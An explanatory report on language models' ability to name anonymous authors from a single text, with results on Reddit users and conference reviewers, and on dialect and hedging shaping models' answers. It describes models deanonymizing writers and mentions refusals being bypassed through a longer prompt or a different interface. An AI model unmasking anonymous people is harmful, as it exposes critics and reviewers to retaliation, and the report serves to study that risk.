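# Can language models tell who wrote a text from its style, and do they treat people differently because of it?

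## Style, authorship and unequal treatment defined

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them for advice about illness, pay and the law, and some teachers and scientific reviewers use them to judge other people's work. In each case the model receives somebody's writing, which contains traces of the writer, such as a regional phrase, a fondness for semicolons, or grammar carried over from a first language. A model might use these traces to work out who the writer is, or what sort of person. It might also answer differently because of them. This section defines the terms needed to keep these two possibilities separate.

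### Style and content

Style is how a text is written: its word choice, grammar, punctuation and layout. Content is what the text says, including its topic, facts and claims. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), a statistical study of the novel's authorship, uses "style" in much the same way. Researchers differ on whether a text's organisation counts as style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a document's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, from its prose, meaning the words that say it, and groups organisation with the ideas. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), a survey of the field, lists organisation as a feature of style.

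Most cases are easier than that. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with the same medical question in two dialects. One version begins "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and the other "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Both then ask whether the writer should see a doctor. The symptom, its duration and the question are the same, so the right advice is too. The version with "done had" is in African American English, which many but not all Black Americans speak, as do some other people. Two texts with the same content and one difference of style form a counterfactual pair.

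Making such pairs takes care, because a dialect has its own grammar. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes 35 pairs built from a documented list of features, including dropped forms of "to be", double negatives and the habitual "be". The habitual "be" in "she be working" means that she usually works, so translating the sentence as "she is working" would change its meaning as well as its dialect.

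In computer code a machine can check part of the separation. Here is one function, in the programming language Python, in two layouts:

```python
def mean(xs): return sum(xs)/len(xs)
```

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Both compute an average by the same steps. Before running a program, Python converts its text into a tree of operations, and spacing differences like these don't affect the tree. Black, a tool that rewrites Python code in one standard layout, relies on this. Its documentation, *The uncompromising code formatter*, describes a check that the new code yields a tree equivalent to the old one. A programmer's style also includes choices beyond layout, such as names. Another programmer might call the list `values`, which changes the tree but not the result, so it still counts as style. But a name such as `patient_ages` would also reveal what the program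 is for.

Hedges, words such as "may" and "appears" that soften a statement, are partly a matter of style and partly a matter of content. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug may lower blood pressure" differ in both tone and meaning, and a trial that found no effect would count much more heavily against the first. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a cautious style to see whether AI reviewers would score them differently. Their instructions allowed the model to make the wording more or less cautious but required it to keep the scope and evidence of each claim fixed. The sample rewrites show how hard that is. In one example, papers "invariably differ" in content and quality in the confident version but "tend also to differ" in the cautious one, so a reader could accept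 the cautious claim and reject the confident one.

The cautious rewrites contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. An automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, with a top score of 1, gave the cautious rewrites 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. When the researchers removed the hedges and the boosters (words that stress certainty), the cautious rewrites' score rose to 0.935. Hedging therefore explains some of the gap, but a similarity score can't show whether a given hedge changed the tone or the claim. An AI reviewer that marks down a heavily hedged paper may be responding to the paper's claims as well as its style.

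### Naming, matching and profiling

Suppose a company with forty employees receives an unsigned letter about unsafe machinery. Authorship attribution means naming the individual who wrote it. Authorship verification asks whether one person wrote two texts, such as the letter and a signed email from the head of maintenance. Author profiling guesses an attribute of the writer, such as whether they grew up speaking Polish or trained as an engineer.

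These tasks fail in different ways. Huang and colleagues distinguish closed attribution, where the candidate list is certain to include the true author, from open attribution, where the author may be missing. A method designed for the closed case will pick one of the forty employees even if a visiting contractor wrote the letter. Verification allows the answer "no", and it doesn't require a name, since it can link two anonymous accounts to one unknown person. Courts often need verification. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of research on identifying programmers, gives the forensic question as "did this person write this?" and reports that few studies address it on its own.

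Language models somewhat blur the line between attribution and profiling, because they can attempt attribution with no list of candidates. Desai and colleagues found that recent models often name a much-published author from a single text but fail to name writers unknown to the model. A wrong name can still reveal something about the writer. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving a model messages written by a friend who publishes little. The model named two of the friend's close friends, including Piper. The attribution was wrong, but it came uncomfortably close as profiling because it identified the social circle whose writing habits the friend shared.

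### Counting common words

Stylometry is the measurement of style to compare texts or infer something about their authors. Its most famous case is *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US Constitution. Twelve of the essays remained in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. The two men wrote so alike that sentence length could not tell them apart, with averages of 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, instead counted individual words, looking for ones whose frequency does not depend on the subject. "War" was unsuitable because it becomes more common when an essay discusses the armed forces. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, appear at a fairly steady rate whatever the topic. The word that best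 distinguished the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

Bayes' theorem turns such a difference into odds:

odds after counting = odds before × P(count if Madison wrote it) / P(count if Hamilton wrote it)

At Hamilton's rate, a 2,000-word essay should contain about six uses of "upon", and at Madison's, an average of a third of one. If each use is an independent rare event, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. That probability is about 0.0025 for Hamilton and 0.72 for Madison, so an essay that never uses "upon" favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Three uses would favour Hamilton by about 20 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson distribution fitted "upon" rather well but fitted "may" and "his" badly, so they also used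 a distribution that lets an author's rate vary from one piece to the next. They assembled a pool of 165 candidate words, most of them much weaker evidence than "upon", and concluded from the combined counts that Madison wrote all twelve papers.

Later researchers kept two of their principles, looking at frequent words and adding up many weak clues (Nerbonne, 2007, *The Exact Analysis of Text*). Delta, a measure that the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, does both. For each common word, it expresses a text's rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the norm, and then it averages the absolute differences between two texts. The candidate author with the smallest average is the best match. Writers pay little attention to their function words, which makes the pattern hard to disguise. The individual choices don't have to be rare. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language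 Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American who sent bombs through the post. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected it to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Many people use each of these expressions, but very few use all twelve.

### Why prediction teaches a model about writers

A stylometrist chooses which words to count, whereas basic training for a language model consists of predicting the next word. Nobody specifies which words to count or trains the model at this stage to identify anyone. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next.

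A language model predicts text better when it knows who is writing. If a model partway through an unsigned *Federalist* essay treats Hamilton and Madison as equally likely authors, the best rate it can assign to "upon" is their average, about 1.6 per thousand words, which is too low for Hamilton and far too high for Madison. If the earlier wording points to Hamilton, a model that uses this evidence can nearly double the probability of "upon". The gain on one word is tiny, but it recurs throughout the training text. Tracking group habits such as dialect helps in the same way, because a message that drops "is" in one sentence is more likely to contain a double negative in the next. Much published writing also carries a byline, which the model also has to predict.

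Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, in predicting the next word, a model can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have produced the text so far. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) restates the argument in terms of compression. The most efficient encoding of many documents may include the hidden variables behind them, such as their authors' beliefs and intentions. This gives a reason to expect models to learn these variables, but doesn't show how much any particular model has learned.

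Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a small scale. They trained separate models from scratch on the books of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, solely to predict text. They then measured each model's loss on held-out books. Assigning each book to the model that predicted it best gave the right author every time. When they repeated the test with parts of the text masked, the models reliably learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight authors from function words alone, and for six from content words alone. The models had learned vocabulary and subject matter at least as readily as grammatical habits, so a correct match does not by itself show which of these the model relied on.

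Each of those models was trained on a single author's writing. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) instead used the predictions of general-purpose models, with no training examples labelled by author. For verification, their method substantially outperformed prompting a model of similar size for an answer. The models had evidently picked up usable information about authors' habits from ordinary pretraining.

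### From style to treatment

Differential treatment is a systematic difference in a model's answers or marks between people, or texts, that are alike in everything relevant to the task. What counts as relevant depends on the task. Spelling is relevant to the mark in a spelling test, but not to whether sudden weight loss calls for a doctor. The difference must be systematic because models also vary from one run to the next, so a single lower mark is weak evidence of differential treatment. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the same papers repeatedly, the scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

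A common worry about language models joins these ideas into a chain:

style → inference about the author → changed treatment

A model may not infer a writer's race from dialect, and when it does infer race, it may not answer differently. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models questions about health, salaries and law, and separately asked them to infer the user's race from the same prompts. Dialect usually didn't lead the models to infer that the writer was Black: GPT-5.2 did so for 9.7% of the prompts in African American English, and Llama 3.1 for 14.5%. Across all cues, including names and explicit statements of race, the researchers found no significant relation between the race GPT-5.2 inferred and its health or legal advice. In its salary advice, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239 in the recommended figure. Showing that the inference causes this difference would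 require an experiment that changes the inference while keeping the text the same.

Style can also affect how a model treats a writer without the model inferring anything about that person. The third model, OLMo-2, never classed a writer as Black based on dialect, yet its answers shifted with dialect more than the other two models' answers did. The ratios of its outcomes for African American English to its outcomes for Standard American English were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks, where 1 would mean parity. One plausible explanation is that a model learns which answers tend to follow which wordings, so a change in wording can change the answer directly. Reading level, a crude measure based on word and sentence length, significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

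Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence from OLMo-2. A model's reply to a question about the user's race is only indirect evidence of what it has inferred, because a guess could be present in its internal activity without appearing in the reply. The hedged papers are a case where the direct route can be explained without any social group. An AI reviewer could give a lower score to a paper full of "appears" and "tends to" because such wording usually accompanies weaker evidence, whoever the author is.

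## Naming the author of a single text

### Kelsey Piper's test

Kelsey Piper used to test new language models privately by giving each one about a thousand words that she had never published and asking who wrote them. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the models generally gave her "flattering wrong answers". On 17 April 2026 she announced that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the day before, had passed the test.

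In The Argument, Piper describes giving Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign political comedy. It named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both bloggers with large followings.

A chatbot may have information about its user that isn't in the text, such as a saved profile or earlier conversations. Piper used an incognito chat with no memory enabled. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and so did Piper through the API, the interface that lets software send text straight to a model. One of her readers tried the same passage and also got Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of the guesses came from a list of writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, the model named Piper every time.

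Piper points out that the start of a political column considerably narrows down who could have written it, so she moved on to kinds of writing she doesn't publish.

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
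| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

A week earlier, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. The application essay is weaker evidence than the rest because it describes competitive debating, which may have revealed that Piper wrote it.

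Piper wrote all five texts, so a model that answered "Kelsey Piper" to anything from her online circle would have passed all five of her tests. One reader suggested that the model favours her name because she is known for asking chatbots to guess authors. The model's wrong guesses about her little-published friends give this some support, since Piper's own name was among them.

Other writers got mixed results. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, found that Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel she had begun almost 20 years before and 1,132 words of a more recent unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. McArdle is well known, but Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor personalities who write on the internet.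 The model still reliably named him when he cleared his custom instructions, set his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and used an incognito chat.

Mills, who has kept a blog for more than ten years, describes in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* pasting a whole post into Claude and accidentally including the blog's title. Claude still could not say who wrote it. Mills argues that Piper is the leading representative of her niche's style and that the model attributes similar writers' work to her. One result in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* fits that account ("truesight" is online slang for this ability). Given a short message in Finnish, the model named Kaj Sotala, a better-known writer than the message's real author, in 23 of 30 runs.

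### One text and no shortlist

A test can show whether a model recognises an author or just names a better-known one with a similar style only if it covers many authors, including obscure ones, and uses texts whose authorship the model cannot have memorised. Desai and colleagues assembled 18,677 such texts.

Most of the texts are reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Like many scientific conferences, ICML asks researchers to review submitted papers anonymously. The collection has 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had co-chaired the conference's programme and ran this part alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews. Six researchers, including four of the study's authors, contributed 398 of their own reviews for other conferences and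 workshops.

The remaining texts are 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 comments of at least 200 words from Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under invented usernames. All are public, but they appeared after Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, so that model cannot have trained on them. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, came out on 9 November. Its stated knowledge cutoff is in June, but such dates generally don't cover the last stages of training, so it could have trained on some of these texts. Opus 5.5 is therefore the more reliable test on the public texts.

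The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers, then gave each model one text at a time. They asked for the author's name (or username, for Reddit), the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model's answer included the account holder's email address when the text was by the account holder, so the researchers used APIs for almost everything.

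The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For papers, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Six researchers' private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
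| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Neither guessing a few favourite names nor memorising answers can explain the ICML result. A random pick from the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list. The scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, but requiring an exact match only lowers Fable 5.2's score to 50.1%. Subject matter and reviewers' citations of their own papers also helped the models, so these figures measure recognition from the whole text, not from style alone.

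Models identify the reviewer much less often for public journal reviews than for conference reviews, largely because AI wrote so many of the journal reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, classed 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the supposed author of only 1–4% of those. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 39% of the rest, and for 78% of the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, which tend to use prominent experts.

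In one of those reviews, the reviewer wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer with 27% confidence. It listed the self-description, the specialist position on growth, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax as its deciding evidence.

Such explanations may be unreliable. Piper found that those she received were often nonsense. For example, ChatGPT told her that her application essay was clearly by someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims from other models' explanations of who wrote ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of them. But even a true claim about a researcher may not be the reason the model named that person.

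Fable 5.2 did not name the author of two thirds of the stories and two thirds of the Reddit comments. Its success rate on Reddit is even lower when counted by user, because the busiest users contribute more comments and are easier to recognise. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. However, models are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments' authors.

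### Who can be named

Fable 5.2 was much more likely to identify Reddit users who were more active in a subreddit, one of the site's topic communities. Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same subreddit over a year. The model identified who wrote 2% of comments by users with no posts or comments there, 13% for users with 1 to 50, 33% for 51 to 200, 54% for 201 to 500 and 69% for more than 500. Results also varied by topic, from 79% of comments in a subreddit about the programming language C++ to 13% in one where people put questions to anthropologists. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on discussions of programming.

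With published fiction too, Fable 5.2 named better-known writers more often. It named the writer of 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. The share was half for writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and for those with more than 10,000, it named the writer of all 34 stories.

Mills's view that only the famous need worry therefore looks half right. Inactive and unpublished writers were close to safe from this method in November 2026. But Fable 5.2 usually identified people who had posted 500 comments under an invented username in one subreddit, and they are not famous in the ordinary sense. It gives their username, which does not reveal a legal identity by itself but links an unsigned text to everything else they posted under that username.

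Activity and book ratings are rough measures of how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, so Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a name or username, asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 never named the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but it correctly named those it had rated 3 76% of the time. Other measures were much worse at predicting which reviewers it would recognise. The best, with a correlation of 0.31, was how often the person's name appears near the name of a major machine-learning conference in a public collection of web text. The correlation was 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations.

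The same comparison on Reddit pairs an account that Opus 5.5 named with one that it did not. The named account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity about 78% of the time. One model's ratings also predict another model's success. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 56% of stories by writers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated at least 1.5, and fewer than 1% of the others. This suggests that the ratings track something about a writer's public record and are not just a quirk of one model.

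Familiarity with a name could raise accuracy even if the model knows nothing about how that person writes, because it produces familiar names more readily. This could explain the zeros. It doesn't explain the 76% well, because the model still had to choose the right person from all the researchers it knows.

Another experiment suggests that models have learned how some people write. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and a subreddit, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written each one. For 166 accounts, the model was familiar with the user and could name them from their real comments. It attributed at least one imitation to the intended user in 74 of these cases. It never did so for the 149 accounts that met neither condition. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they may not fool a human reader. But anyone who relies on a model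 to identify an author has to allow for the possibility that the text was forged with another model's help.

Users can also set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The researchers tested the effect of this setting on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts, chosen to cover all levels of familiarity. The table shows the percentage of comments that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly.

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
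|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| A little familiar | 8.0 | 6.7 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Extra reasoning helps a lot with people the model barely knows but makes no difference for people it knows very well. Only 19 accounts fall in the "a little familiar" row, so the exact figures there are uncertain, but Opus 5.5 shows a similar rise, from 11.2% to 33.6%. Desai and colleagues compare this with factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. The main results understate what Fable 5.2 can do, because those runs used high effort and most of the gain comes at maximum effort.

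Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though part of this gap may come from who gets to publish long stories. Among the private reviews, it identified the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter notes in which a senior reviewer sums up the others' opinions. Piper's 125 words are therefore a poor guide to how much text a model needs to identify most people.

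Even within this small group, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior contributors more often, on 66% of their ordinary reviews compared with 23% for the other four.

### Confidence and refusals

The best models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which can make even an accuracy of 31% useful to someone trying to unmask a critic. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. That quarter contained about four fifths of all its correct answers. Only about 7% of the remaining answers were correct, so a user could discard them and lose few correct identifications.

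The stated confidences are too low, since answers given with 25% confidence were right more than one time in four. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

Other models are much less reliable than Opus 5.5. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 25%, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right about half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 7% of the time, although its average stated confidence was 43%. A manager who asked DeepSeek who wrote an anonymous complaint would probably get a confident answer that almost certainly named the wrong person.

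Even Fable 5.2 names the wrong person in about one in seven or eight of its answers above the 25% mark. The error rate could well be higher in a workplace, because many employees have never published anything online, while every author in the public collection had.

Asking the same question several times gives another check on the answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same name all five times for 404 comments, and that name was right for 310 of them (77%). Wrong answers usually changed from run to run, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, as the 23 votes for Kaj Sotala show.

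Companies could train their models to decline requests to name an author, and Anthropic's models sometimes do decline. In the main experiment, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still on fewer than 2% of texts. If answers such as "anonymous" are counted too, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of texts, mostly because it found too little evidence.

The low refusal rate depends on both the interface and the prompt. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the API but for 323 of them through Claude Code. On 500 comments, the researchers then compared their long prompt, which asks for detailed evidence, with a plain question. Through Claude Code, the model refused 199 times with the long prompt and 443 times with the plain question. Through the API, it refused 16 times with the long prompt and 77 times with the plain question. It most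 often gave the harm of naming the wrong person as its reason and rarely mentioned privacy.

These refusals show that the model can be made to decline far more often than it does now, but they offer little protection as long as a different prompt or route can get around them. When Claude hesitated to identify a student from an application essay, Piper got an answer with a somewhat longer prompt. Writers can do little to protect themselves either. Deleting old posts doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, and having an AI rewrite a text lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

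### Adding web search or a list of candidates

Models can identify people more often when they have more than a single text and their own memory to draw on. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave models with web search a summary of what each of 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum. The system correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at one to four dollars per profile. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify. In a separate test with about 89,000 candidate accounts, it found the right Hacker News account for 45% of LinkedIn profiles, with 99% of its matches correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues caution that their targets were easier than most, since all of these forum users had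 openly linked their accounts to their real names. The systems also relied heavily on facts such as jobs and interests, so the results are only weak evidence about style.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, linked anonymous texts to each other without naming anyone. Nine people tested the system on a total of 25 reviews they had written for another machine-learning conference, ICLR. Its five best matches included another review by the same person in 7 of the 25 cases (28%), and its 20 best did so in 11 (44%), compared with 0.03% and 0.13% for random guessing. In much smaller collections, the top 20 contained a match for 94% of blog posts and 88% of company emails. This approach needs a second text by the same author in the collection, but it doesn't require the model to recognize the author, so it can link texts by people whom Fable 5.2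 could not name.

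## How much of the recognition is style

A model could name many authors with almost no use of style, by identifying a text's topic and naming the most prolific writer on it. Reports of these results still often credit style alone. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), for example, describes people's word choice and sentence structure as nearly as unique as their fingerprints.

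This rival explanation accounts for much of the evidence. If it is right, models should do best with people who publish a lot, and they do. Reviewers usually assess papers close to their own research, so the subject of a review narrows down who wrote it. The explanation also fits some of the mistakes. On Hacker News, mtlynch discussed three wrong guesses Claude made about who wrote one text. The three writers it named had very different styles, which suggested that it was relying on topic and favouring prolific writers.

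A small amount of content can be enough for a model to identify the author. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, a couple of sentences about a Finnish person testing the model's ability to identify people led it to bring up the author's name. McArdle removed some of the most specific biographical details from her mother's eulogy before testing it, but a eulogy has to contain some biography. Systems trained specifically to recognise authors also learn to associate an author with a subject instead of a style, which *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls topic confusion.

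### Self-citations and topics

When Desai and colleagues removed names from the journal reviews, they left in reviewers' citations of their own papers. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contain such a citation. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and for 17% of the rest. The other three leading models named the reviewer for 60–76% of the reviews with a self-citation and roughly 10–13% of those without.

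The gap overstates how much a self-citation helps a model identify a reviewer, because the two groups of reviews differ in other ways. People who cite their own work have published in the field, so a model's training data is more likely to include them. They also seem to have written more of their reviews themselves. Pangram classed 21 of the 106 self-citing reviews as AI-generated (20%), compared with 749 of the other 1,453 (52%). Excluding the reviews Pangram flagged raises Gemini 4 Argon's success rate on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%. To isolate the citation's effect, researchers would have to delete it and test the same review again.

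Self-citations can't explain most of the successes either, since about three quarters of Fable 5.2's correct answers were for reviews that contain none.

Desai and colleagues also tested how well a model could name an author from the topic alone. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract for each of 34 new papers on language processing, all of which Pangram had classed as human-written. They asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher who work on the problem, and told it they were not asking who wrote the paper. They counted a match if either name belonged to any co-author. They ran a similar test on the 789 journal reviews that Pangram had not classed as AI-generated.

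| Task | What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Right name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Papers | Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Papers | Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |
| Reviews | Title and abstract of the reviewed paper | Who reviewed this? | 2.0% |
| Reviews | Full review | Who wrote this? | 28.4% |

A broad topic is rarely enough for a model to identify an author of a paper, but a precise description of the research is enough about half the time. The rise from 53% with the abstract to 76% with the full text doesn't measure the effect of style alone. The full text contains more of the authors' prose, but also their experiments, choice of comparisons and in-text citations. The question changed too, and a model might give different names when asked who wrote something than when asked who works on it. The 53% may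 also partly reflect style, because the abstract is a paragraph of the authors' prose. The sample is small, and the difference of 23 percentage points is eight papers.

The reviews provide better evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the model just names a likely expert on the reviewed paper. That strategy succeeded only 2% of the time, while Opus 5.5 reached 28.4%. But the model could still have used the content of a review, such as the objections its writer raises and the earlier work they say the paper should discuss. Desai and colleagues' ethics approval did not cover running the topic test on the ICML reviews, so their best-known result, the 55% for Fable 5.2, has no topic control.

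### Keeping the topic fixed

Another approach is to keep the content and remove the style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tests a classifier that identifies the author of a scientific abstract by finding the most similar abstracts of known authorship. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts. When the researchers had a language model write style-neutral abstracts from outlines of the same papers, accuracy fell to 31.0%, still far above chance. Content alone was therefore enough for more than half of the classifier's accuracy. The 22-point drop can't all be attributed to style, because an abstract written from an outline can also lose details of content.

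Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Claude*, instead used Reddit threads in which several people write about the same thing. They gave models each thread as a plain list of sentences and asked whether the author changed between each sentence and the next. The threads had three levels of difficulty, and in the hard ones the topic stays much the same throughout. They prompted the models to ignore topic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings.

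The researchers scored the answers by macro F1, which gives equal weight to detecting changes and detecting their absence. A perfect score is 1, and placing three changes at random scores 0.49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 0.86 on the easy threads, 0.82 on the medium ones and 0.66 on the hard ones. On a smaller sample of hard threads, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.51 to 0.56.

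Claude's drop on the hard threads suggests that changes of topic had been helping it, and its remaining lead over guessing suggests some sensitivity to style. Römisch and colleagues also checked whether Claude tended to report a new author where neighbouring sentences differed in meaning. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2 on the easy threads and about −0.1 on the hard ones. But this measure would miss other signs of a change of author in a conversation. For example, "Thanks, that worked" after a set of instructions almost certainly comes from someone else, whatever its style.

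Miralles-González and colleagues try to separate style from content in the calculation itself. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the writer of a signed email also wrote an anonymous letter.

1. A language model rewrites both texts in a neutral style, keeping as much of the meaning as possible.
2. The investigator builds a prompt from the neutral email followed by the real email, as an example of how to turn neutral prose into this person's prose.
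3. The prompt continues with the neutral letter.
4. The investigator does not let the model write the next part, but measures how probable it considers each word of the real letter, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities.
5. Some letters are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them. To correct for this, the investigator subtracts a baseline: the score for the same letter with no example, or with examples taken from other texts.
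6. The investigator swaps the email and the letter, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. A result above a chosen threshold means "same author".

In symbols, the score for one direction is:

score = average log P(letter | neutral letter, neutral email, email) − baseline

The model can already get the letter's content from the neutral letter, so the email should help mainly by showing how its author writes. If the email raises the average log-probability by 0.1, each word of the letter becomes about 10% more probable on average, since e^0.1 is about 1.105.

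Miralles-González and colleagues tested the method on Reddit discussions with three levels of topic control. With their largest model, the F1 score was 84% on the first level, 80% on the second and 69% on the third, where topic helps least. STAR, a system trained on labelled examples of many authors' writing, scored 80%, 77% and 58%. The new method's advantage is largest where topic helps least, as we would expect if it picks up style. In a fan fiction test that crossed fictional worlds, so that shared characters and settings could not link an author's stories, it chose the right author 70% of the time, compared with 63% for STAR.

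Some content can still affect the result. If the neutral rewrite drops a technical term that appears in both the email and the letter, the email will help the model predict that term. Miralles-González and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content. They cite Mikros and Argiri, who found that several supposedly topic-neutral measures of style vary with topic.

Language models can therefore use style when topic is of little help, but they do much better with both. The task in these experiments is also easier than Piper's, because the model can compare two passages instead of having to name the author from memory. The topic tests on papers and reviews only approximate naming from memory with the content held fixed, so this evidence doesn't establish that models can name an author from style alone.

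### Naming friends and naming the famous

Wrong answers can also show what a model is relying on. Besides misattributing the messages of Piper's little-published friend, Claude said a second friend's writing was by yet another member of the circle. In The Argument, Piper says such errors come from verbal habits that people pick up from their subculture.

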